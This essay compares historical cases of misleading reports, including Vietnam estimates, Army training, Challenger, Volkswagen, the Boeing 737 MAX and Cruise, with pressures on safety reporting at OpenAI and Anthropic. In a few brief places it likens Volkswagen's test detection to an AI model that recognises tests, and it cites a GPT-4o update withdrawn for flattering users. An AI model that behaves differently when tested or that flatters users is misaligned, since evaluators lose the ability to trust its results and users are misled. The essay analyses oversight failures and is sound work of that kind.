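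### What the low estimate cost

In November 1967, General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam, told the National Press Club in Washington that he was "absolutely certain" the enemy was losing. The Tet Offensive began about two months later. In its first two days, Communist forces attacked 39 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals as well as Saigon, where they got into the grounds of the US Embassy. The offensive destroyed much of the public's trust in statements like Westmoreland's, and on March 31 President Johnson announced that he would not run for reelection.

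The low estimate was probably not the main cause of the surprise, however. Most of the CIA's Vietnam analysts still believed the higher figures, yet those at headquarters dismissed a December warning from the agency's Saigon office that a major offensive was coming. Carver passed the warning to Rostow with a note questioning its assumptions. After the attack, Johnson and Rostow cited the warning as evidence that they had known what to expect.

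The estimate made it hard to understand what had happened. On March 25 General William DePuy told Johnson's senior advisers that the enemy had suffered a crushing defeat. Arthur Goldberg, a former Supreme Court justice, compared the claimed casualties with MACV's figure for enemy strength and found that hardly anyone should be left. "Who, then, are we fighting?" he asked. With hypothetical losses of 50,000 dead and 150,000 wounded, an army of 208,000 would have only 8,000 left. But if many of the dead were militia who were never counted in the 208,000, the army could still be large.

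### More training than the calendar allows

The peacetime Army asked for proof that soldiers had completed their training. *Stifled Innovation* (Wong, 2002) describes a task force at the Army War College that added up everything higher headquarters required of company commanders, usually captains. The task force found more than 100 requirements and estimated how long each one took.

Days available: 365 − 109 = 256

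Days required: 254 + 43 = 297

Weekends, holidays and other days without training took up 109 days of the year, leaving 256 for training. The Army required 297 days of training, of which 254 were related to the unit's mission and 43 covered other subjects, such as the benefits of an honorable discharge. Commanders were therefore 41 days short. Even without the non-mission training, they would have had only two days a year for anything they wanted to add. A company that used every available day could complete about 86% of what the Army required. The exact shortfall depends on estimates of how long the training takes, but those estimates would have to be much too high for all of it to fit.

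The problem remained ten years later. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing for deployment could finish all their mandatory training and administrative tasks.

For *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) held discussions with "scores of officers" and some civilians to find out what commanders reported in this situation. The participants included captains at two bases, majors, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never sent a false report, but after about 20 minutes they usually started to talk about "fudging" or "checking the box" and gave examples.

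One captain said that a nine-man squad would have its smartest member take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another, who had to give sexual assault training while deployed, gathered the platoons around their radios and told them not to touch girls. A third reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, although he expected them to break down if anyone ordered him to move them.

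The people who received these reports knew they were unreliable, because many had once written similar ones. A Pentagon staff officer said nobody believed the data. Wong and Gerras call this "mutually agreed deception". An officer who truthfully reported 85% would look worse than all the colleagues who had reported 100%. This pressure differs from that behind the Vietnam estimate, where officials needed a particular number to defend a war.

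The discussions can't show how common inaccurate reporting was. Wong and Gerras do not say exactly how many people they spoke to or how they chose them. They also pressed for details when officers gave vague answers, which may have drawn out honest admissions but could have encouraged some people to exaggerate. Their conclusion that most Army officers routinely lie goes too far. Still, officers of several ranks at several locations described the same practices, and they had little to gain by admitting to them. A 1970 War College study also found that inaccurate reporting was "rampant" at every rank it sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general.

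Some false reports concerned serious matters. After a roadside bomb injured two lieutenants, a captain falsified how far one of them had been from the blast so that the unit would not have to evacuate him for a possible brain injury. Others stopped reporting contact with the enemy because each report required a PowerPoint slide. A false certificate for a pointless course may do little harm, but officers disagreed about which requirements were pointless. Wong and Gerras recommend that the Army cut its requirements, accept honest reports of 85% compliance, and check minor matters by sampling or audits instead of requiring an officer's signature.

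### Afghan forces on paper

Officers also told Wong and Gerras about inflated ratings of foreign partner forces. An American unit would rate its partners poorly when it arrived and raise the rating as it prepared to leave. This let each unit show progress during its tour, whether or not the partners had improved.

To withdraw from Afghanistan, the United States spent more than $80 billion on an Afghan army and police force that it hoped would eventually fight alone. The American command responsible for building these forces also rated them. *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments*, a 2010 audit by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog created by Congress, found that the ratings had overstated what Afghan units could do. One police district in the north had earned the top rating in 2009, but when the auditors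 asked to visit some months later, they learned that it was too dangerous.

The command then introduced a new rating system, and in 2011 it changed the highest grade from "independent" to "independent with advisors". The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the new wording was partly responsible for a reported increase in top-rated units. As with the Vietnamese militias, the comparison over time was misleading even though the definition could be defended.

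The number of Afghan troops was also uncertain, because commanders could collect pay for "ghost soldiers" who existed only on the payroll. When the command in Afghanistan switched in 2019 from the Afghan ministries' own totals to a biometric payroll system, the reported strength fell by tens of thousands. The United States had seen the same problem in Vietnam, where Westmoreland thought that about 10% of the South Vietnamese forces' official strength might not be there, and another American adviser, John Paul Vann, estimated 20%.

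SIGAR also interviewed hundreds of people for studies on the lessons of the war. The Washington Post sued for the interview notes and published them in December 2019 as *The Afghanistan Papers*. Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who had advised American commanders in 2013 and 2014, said that officials had altered every data point to present the best possible picture. He was speaking from memory, and "every" is surely too strong. But other officials also described a large gap between the public statements and what they had seen, and SIGAR's audits, which did not rely on memory, had found some of the same problems.

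On July 8, 2021, President Biden said the Taliban was unlikely to overrun the country, because 300,000 well-equipped Afghan troops faced about 75,000 Taliban fighters. More than a third of the 300,000 were police. Kabul fell on August 15. Khalid Payenda, who had just resigned as Afghanistan's finance minister, later told the BBC that most of the 300,000 had never existed, though he had his own reasons to blame the generals.

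The collapse of the Afghan forces showed that their reported troop total was a poor guide to whether the government would survive. It did not show how many of those soldiers existed only on paper, because real soldiers can also stop fighting. SIGAR concluded in 2022 that the most important cause of the collapse was the withdrawal of American troops and contractors, whom the Afghans depended on for air support and maintenance. Even an accurate rating of "independent with advisors" could not show that a unit would hold out after the advisors had left.

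Independent counts of soldiers or bodies would have helped in both wars, because the officers who supplied the numbers gained from showing progress. Such counts would have done little for a captain who had 256 days to complete 297 days of training, and who needed fewer requirements or permission to report completing only 86% of the training. More careful counting would not have settled which Vietnamese villagers belonged in the total, so MACV should have published totals under both the old and new categories for both years. A comparison with AI companies would need to establish who loses by reporting a bad result, whether staff can meet the requirements they certify, and whether definitions have changed between reports.

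## Corporate reports that misrepresented real conditions

Military officers mostly report to their own superiors, but a company also reports to customers and regulators who can reject its product. Morton Thiokol, Volkswagen, Boeing and Cruise each gave a customer or regulator a document that left out something important that some of their employees knew. Thiokol's managers were overconfident, Volkswagen lied, and the people who investigated or judged Boeing and Cruise disagreed about whether those companies meant to mislead.

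### What NASA's launch officials didn't hear

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber gaskets called O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters, and hot gas escaped. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the rocket motors under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. NASA's approval process began with contractors certifying in writing that their parts were ready to fly, so its top officials depended on what companies told them.

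Gas had damaged O-rings on several shuttle flights before Challenger's last one. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which is meant to stop flights until the problem is under control. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Thiokol signed its certificate for Challenger's last flight on January 9. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither the certificate nor any other paper in the flight's readiness reviews mentioned the O-ring problems. The officials in charge of the shuttle program and the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

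Some warnings lost important details before they reached top-level reviewers. After a shuttle flight in January 1985 with O-rings at 53°F, the coldest until then, Thiokol wrote an 18-page analysis in which it judged the risk acceptable but noted that low temperatures made leaks past the seal more likely. The Rogers Commission found that staff cut the 18 pages to a single chart for the top-level review, with no mention of temperature.

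NASA headquarters received a detailed history of the O-ring damage in August 1985. The commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight, but the briefing concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In December, Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem in its tracking system, even though a task force was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked the Thiokol engineer Brian Russell why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's system listed the problem as closed on January 23, five days before the launch. Mulloy later said the closure was an error.

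### One in 100 or one in 100,000

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. The estimates in his *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* ranged from about 1 in 100, given by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, given by management. If management was right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

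NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of these rockets were new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature rockets. Great care might get the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. A shuttle used two boosters, which roughly doubled the risk.

Engineers also disagreed about how likely the shuttle's main engines were to fail. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance at 1 in 10,000, while Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300. An independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The manufacturer's engineers were the most optimistic, so technical knowledge alone didn't make people cautious.

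NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing one, but this record was weak evidence of safety. If 1 flight in 100 ended in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.99^24, or about 79%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 24 successes is about 12%. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost 2 of 135 flights, or 1 in 68, close to the engineers' estimate.

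Officials also treated damage as evidence of safety. On one earlier flight, gas had eroded an O-ring a third of its radius deep. In a test, a ring had failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that if a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam shouldn't have cracked at all. The erosion was also hard to predict. Models put the maximum possible at 0.07 to 0.09 inches, but in April 1985 an O-ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches.

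### The night before the launch

On January 27, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F at launch time. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold, stiff O-rings would seal too slowly. In a conference call that evening, the company recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F, because nobody had flown with colder ones.

George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. But Hardy also said he would not launch against the contractor's advice, so Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its recommendation.

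Thiokol's staff instead asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favor of it. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers. Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. At Hardy's request, it sent a signed fax.

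Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its motor was ready. That night his team had tried to prove that the motor would fail, and couldn't. The evidence wasn't good enough to prove either, so the decision depended on who had the burden of proof.

The engineers had better evidence than they realized. The people on the call compared the temperatures of flights with O-ring damage, one of which had launched at 75°F, and saw no clear pattern. They had left out the flights without damage. Among all 24 flights in the commission's comparison, O-rings had suffered damage on 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above and on all 4 at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is:

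(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

This is about 1 in 300, although choosing the cutoff after seeing the data makes the pattern look a little stronger than it is. The forecast was also far below 53°F, so even a good chart would have required some guesswork.

At about 5 a.m., Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that they had resolved it. Lucas also saw the fax, which gave the company's final position but included too little about the disagreement for him to understand how serious it was. He later said he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The heads of the shuttle program and the launch director heard nothing about the disagreement.

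### Mistake or misconduct?

The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging and against its engineers' views "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticized Marshall managers for trying to solve serious problems themselves without telling their superiors.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because it looked like a typical case of managers breaking rules under pressure, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Her archive included more than 200,000 documents from NASA and its contractors. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, she concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules and made a terrible mistake.

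Vaughan calls her explanation "the normalization of deviance". When a booster first came back with unexpected damage, engineers treated it as an increased risk. They looked for a cause, fixed it, ran tests and calculated that the joint could tolerate the damage. They then classified the damage as an acceptable risk and judged the next incident against it. Most flights had no booster damage, incidents seemed to have separate, local causes, and everyone expected a newly designed reusable spacecraft to need repairs. The amount of damage engineers accepted therefore grew through a series of decisions that each looked reasonable.

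Reviewers outside the booster team were supposed to catch such errors. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on each team's own analysis. They could challenge what the team presented but rarely noticed a mistaken assumption behind it. An AI company could develop the same problem if it accepted a small breach of instructions by one model and then judged the next model by whether it was much worse than the first.

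*The Challenger Accident*, a history of the Marshall center, offers a third account. It argues that the commission oversimplified events and that Marshall's managers sincerely believed the joints were safe. It also reports that two Marshall engineers had called the design "completely unacceptable" in January 1979. Managers gave more weight to successful test firings. They may well have been sincere, but they had reasons to doubt the joint years before anyone flew with it.

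These accounts agree more than Vaughan's criticism of the commission suggests. The commission also wrote that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they "got away with it last time". The main dispute is whether the rules required Mulloy to tell the program's head, Arnold Aldrich, about the argument. Mulloy testified that they didn't, because the launch violated no written criterion and his own level of management had settled the matter. Aldrich testified that critical problems had to go to him. Both could be right if the managers at Marshall honestly thought the problem was no longer critical.

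Vaughan's account of gradual acceptance better explains why NASA kept flying with damaged seals. She also reports that all but one of Thiokol's engineers ended the call expecting more damage but not a catastrophe, and that their hurried charts contained errors. But gradual acceptance doesn't explain why Thiokol changed its position that night. The commission's explanation fits that change better, because Thiokol's engineers refused to accept 26°F as normal and its managers overruled them within about half an hour of a customer's complaint.

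Vaughan argues that punishing managers does little to prevent accidents if they don't realize they are doing anything dangerous. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after insulating foam hit its wing, and the investigation's findings were similar to those about Challenger.

### Volkswagen's clean cars

Volkswagen deliberately deceived regulators. From the 2009 model year, it sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and made the cars run more cleanly during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. In the official test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software could detect this from clues such as the steering wheel's position, the speed and how long the engine had been running, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's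 September 2015 notice of violation.

The evidence came from a small university project, reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to know how European diesels performed on American roads. West Virginia University heard about the project in November 2012 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016). Thiruvengadam (2019) recalls that the university proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received about $69,000, and he adds that "serendipity played a major role".

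The researchers fitted two Volkswagens and a BMW with portable instruments and drove them on set routes in California, chosen to include the conditions found in large American cities. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometers, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. The ICCT also had two of the cars tested on a dynamometer at the California Air Resources Board, the state's air pollution regulator.

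Two Volkswagens met the federal nitrogen oxide limit of 0.07 grams per mile on a dynamometer but exceeded it on the road. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, or roughly 1 to 2.5 grams per mile, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). A BMW mostly met the limit on the road, except on a hilly route.

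High emissions on the road could have had an innocent explanation, such as hills or heavy traffic. A simple breakdown was less likely, because the same Volkswagens ran cleanly on the dynamometer. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could also be fairly clean on the road. The researchers got new information by measuring the cars in conditions that Volkswagen's software didn't treat as a test. Repeating the official test would have been useless, as it is with an AI model that recognizes every test.

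The study covered only three cars and did not identify the software or prove intent. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's regulators tested updated cars and still found high emissions. They and the EPA then refused to approve the company's 2016 diesels without a proper explanation. In August 2015 a Volkswagen employee ignored his superiors' instructions and told a California official that the cars behaved differently on the dynamometer than on the road. The company formally admitted the deception on September 3.

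Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. In the statement of facts for its plea, it admitted that supervisors had turned to software that cheated emissions tests around 2006, after realizing that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet the new American limits and sell well. Volkswagen therefore planned its dishonest certificates from the start, whereas the Thiokol managers who recommended launching the space shuttle Challenger seem to have believed what they signed.

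### What Boeing told the regulator

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both, a faulty sensor triggered software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS was supposed to do this only when the nose was too high, but it relied on one sensor at a time.

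Boeing had strong commercial reasons to keep pilot training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required simulator training for the MAX, according to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee. The committee also found 2013 meeting notes in which Boeing staff worried that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training.

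Boeing first designed MCAS to act only in unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016 it extended the software to much lower speeds, including those just after takeoff. The company told the FAA staff who assessed the aircraft's design about this change, but not the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decided what pilots needed to learn. The group believed pilots would almost never encounter MCAS, so it agreed to leave the software out of its 2017 training report. MCAS was also left out of airlines' manuals and training.

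Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, had asked for the omission. In November 2016, after seeing MCAS act at low speed in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". His earlier statements to the FAA may therefore have been an honest error. But he didn't correct them, and two months later he reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from the report.

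The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to act on its behalf during certification, although Boeing paid and managed them. In a 2016 internal survey that the House committee published, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and wasn't limited to the MAX, so it can't show how often pressure changed a decision. The committee also found that some of these employees knew a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with results he considered catastrophic, but none of them told the FAA.

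In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration's Aircraft Evaluation Group. Prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines. Prosecutors said the misconduct was not pervasive and did not involve senior management. In March 2022 a jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, of fraud. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers kept him uninformed and that he was a scapegoat.

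The Securities and Exchange Commission also fined Boeing $200 million in 2022 for misleading investors after the crashes about the aircraft's safety. In May 2024, a few months after a panel blew off a nearly new MAX in flight, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to enforce an adequate program against fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal in December. Prosecutors then reached a new agreement worth more than $1.1 billion that did not require a guilty plea. In November 2025 the judge dismissed the charge at the prosecutors' request, although he doubted that this served the public interest. Victims' families appealed.

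A company's admission of fraud and an employee's acquittal can both be right, because a settlement doesn't test the evidence against an individual the way a trial does. The records show more clearly that Boeing gave different parts of the FAA different information. An auditor who checked only whether Boeing had told "the FAA" about the change to MCAS could have concluded that it had and missed the discrepancy.

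### What Cruise left out of its crash report

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision and began pulling the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for car safety. Its written report, submitted the next day, described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out why. The firm's report, published in January 2024, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials on October 3.

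According to the law firm, Cruise's staff had planned to rely on the full video to show officials what happened. A bad internet connection disrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Executives were preoccupied with correcting news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact, which a human driver had caused. But they told reporters only about the first part of the accident and showed them a video that ended before the dragging.

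Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators. This is plausible for the meetings, because Cruise tried to play a video that showed the dragging. However, Cruise had hired the firm, and technical trouble with the video cannot explain why the written report left out the dragging, which would have taken one sentence to describe.

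In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reporting. That November, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission is stronger evidence of intent than anything in the law firm's conclusions, but Cruise may have made it because it preferred a fairly small fine to a trial. The admission also doesn't establish what each of the 100 employees intended, and some probably assumed that a colleague had told the regulators.

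The omission hurt Cruise much more than the fines did. On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because, it said, Cruise had withheld the footage of the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the department the full video. Its chief executive resigned in November, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

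### The four cases compared

| Case | Who knew | What the document said | What exposed the gap | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers and managers at Thiokol and Marshall | The certificate omitted the O-ring problems; the later fax recommended launching | The loss of the shuttle and a public inquiry | 19 days from the certificate; over four years from the first O-ring damage |
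| Volkswagen | Engineers and supervisors who developed or approved the software | The cars met emissions limits | Road tests, retests by regulators and an employee who spoke up | About seven years from the first sales; 16 months from the university's report |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Technical pilots and engineers; some FAA staff knew of the change to MCAS | The training report omitted MCAS | The first crash and later investigations | Nearly two years from Forkner's message to the crash |
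| Cruise | More than 100 employees | The report described the collision but omitted the dragging | The full video and California's suspension order | Three weeks from the report to the suspension |

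## Pressures on safety reporting inside AI companies

Investigators eventually obtained internal files from Thiokol, Volkswagen and Boeing. Few comparable files from AI companies are public, so claims about pressure on their safety staff rest on documents, sworn testimony, named accounts and anonymous sources. Outsiders can check a document's wording, and a witness under oath risks prosecution for lying. But documents aren't always the best evidence, because a company may write one to defend itself, while an anonymous tester may know exactly what happened.

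| Claim | Best public evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cut the time for safety tests | Testers and staff who spoke to newspapers | Anonymous sources |
| OpenAI released a model despite testers' doubts | OpenAI's own account | Document |
| OpenAI threatened departing employees' shares | Exit papers | Document |
| Its chief executive misinformed the board about safety processes | A former director's interview | Named account |
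| The chief executive had a pattern of lying | A co-founder's deposition, partly secondhand | Sworn testimony |
| Fear of lawsuits changes what researchers write | A judge's ruling about Meta's research on teenagers | Document, but not about AI safety tests |
| Anthropic has financial reasons to release models quickly | Its stock market prospectus | Document |
| Staff doubt that they can control unreleased models | More than two dozen people who spoke to Axios | Anonymous sources |
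| Bad test results stopped a release | OpenAI's statements | Document and named account |

### Release dates and shorter tests

In April 2025 Cristina Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, compared with the six months it spent on safety work before releasing GPT-4. She cited eight unnamed people familiar with the testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

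Suppose that a dangerous ability takes testers 60 days to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each day. The chance that they find it within t days is:

P = 1 − e^(−t/60)

This gives about 95% for six months and 11% for a week. If automation makes the testers five times as fast, the figure for a week rises to 44%. OpenAI's reply could therefore be true even if the shorter tests missed much more. It also matters whether automated tests cover the abilities that people used to discover late, through unplanned testing.

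The Washington Post had published a similar story in July 2024, also based on anonymous sources. The sources said OpenAI compressed its tests of GPT-4o for dangerous abilities into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

The evidence is stronger for an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, because OpenAI described the mistake itself. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt "off", but automated tests and trials with users looked good, so the company released it. The update flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company wrote that the release "was the wrong call", according to NBC Los Angeles' *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products*. In this case the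 warning reached the people who decided on the release, but they gave it less weight than the test results, which did not measure what the testers had noticed.

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic told investors that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The company thus admitted that testing time could run short, though not that it already had.

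### Shares and exit agreements

Employees of AI companies usually receive part of their pay in shares, so a finding that delays a product can cost them money. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit papers also required departing employees to promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned, according to Kelsey Piper's reporting in Vox. They couldn't tell anyone that the promise existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

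Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He apologized for the clause and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. His signature doesn't prove that he knew about the clause, since executives sign many papers they haven't read closely. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from the promise unless it bound both sides.

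Anthropic had also used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that this conflicted with the company's mission and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

The OpenAI papers are solid evidence of pressure on former employees, but they provide little about test reports, which employees write while still at the company. Nobody has linked the clause to a specific finding that was kept secret. The clause probably let any misleading report go uncorrected for longer, because the people best able to correct it had promised to keep quiet.

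Ordinary shares can discourage criticism without any such clause. Anthropic gives employees extra votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, as Zvi explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees who pledge shares give up the personal gain, but those who care about the charity still have an incentive to protect the share price.

### What OpenAI's executives told the board

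OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid", and he returned within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove him, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, and that directors therefore couldn't tell how well these were working. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

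Bret Taylor, who had become the board's chair, said he was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He cited a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

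Toner and WilmerHale were answering different questions. A board can dismiss an executive for being untrustworthy without thinking any product is dangerous, even if some of what he misreported concerned safety. The full review might show whether Toner's specific claims were correct, but OpenAI published only a summary.

Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman had told directors that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. If this account is accurate, directors discovered the error by asking for the underlying paperwork, which any board could do regularly.

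In October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed under oath, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, that while on the board he had written a 52-page memo to the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people involved. The deposition is strong evidence that Sutskever distrusted what Altman told colleagues, but weaker evidence for each alleged lie, because he knew of some only secondhand.

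### Findings that could end up in court

A written warning can help a plaintiff show that a company knew about a danger. This gives employees a reason to phrase findings mildly, talk about them instead of writing them down, or send them through lawyers to keep them confidential.

Lawsuits have already cited reports about testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleged that the company had compressed months of planned testing of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has since sued OpenAI over its safety record, and that the state's attorney general has accused the company of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The claims in both complaints are allegations and are not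 themselves evidence.

The clearest example of lawyers shaping research comes from outside AI safety. In October 2025 a judge in Washington found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to "remove" or "block" parts of their research on harm to teenagers to limit the company's liability. The ruling was preliminary and concerned whether Meta could keep the advice confidential. Meta said these were routine legal discussions and that nobody had deleted any findings.

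There is little direct evidence of this practice among AI safety testers. The motive exists, since Anthropic warned investors that it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But legal risk can also encourage a company to test and keep records, because a jury may be harsher on a company that never looked for an obvious danger. An investigator would need successive drafts of the same report, with their editors' names, to find out which effect is stronger. Whistleblower protection laws can help a tester pass such drafts to a regulator, but only if someone wrote the finding down.

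### Investors and Anthropic's listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading in late November. The prospectus has 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the one from the rocket and AI company SpaceX. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it also said that it regularly makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe to release and can't guarantee that it will identify every ability it should restrict.

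The length of such a list of risks is a poor measure of candor, because companies that go public usually disclose many risks. Investors who lose money may sue over any they weren't told about. The financial sections are more informative about pressure. Anthropic's income depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while much of its spending on computers is fixed.

The Wall Street Journal, which Zvi quotes, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which can't be canceled. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, or roughly $5 billion to $7 billion every six weeks. Holding back a model wouldn't waste all of this money, because the computers can do other work, but Anthropic would still have to pay for them.

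Anthropic has nevertheless accepted one delay of that length, postponing pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for new advanced models by six weeks. The company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. Business Today reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted brutal calls with investors if rivals pulled ahead. Shareholders can't easily force a release, because the founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. But the founders still have to choose to resist investors, and Zvi reads the prospectus as committing them to a risky plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless AI did much of the work of improving AI.

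That plan matters for Anthropic's safety reports because the company wants models that come close to its threshold for automated AI research and also decides whether they have crossed it. Nothing in the prospectus shows that money has influenced these decisions so far, but an outside reviewer would be right to examine them more closely than decisions about, say, biological weapons, where the dangerous ability isn't central to the business.

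### What staff told Axios

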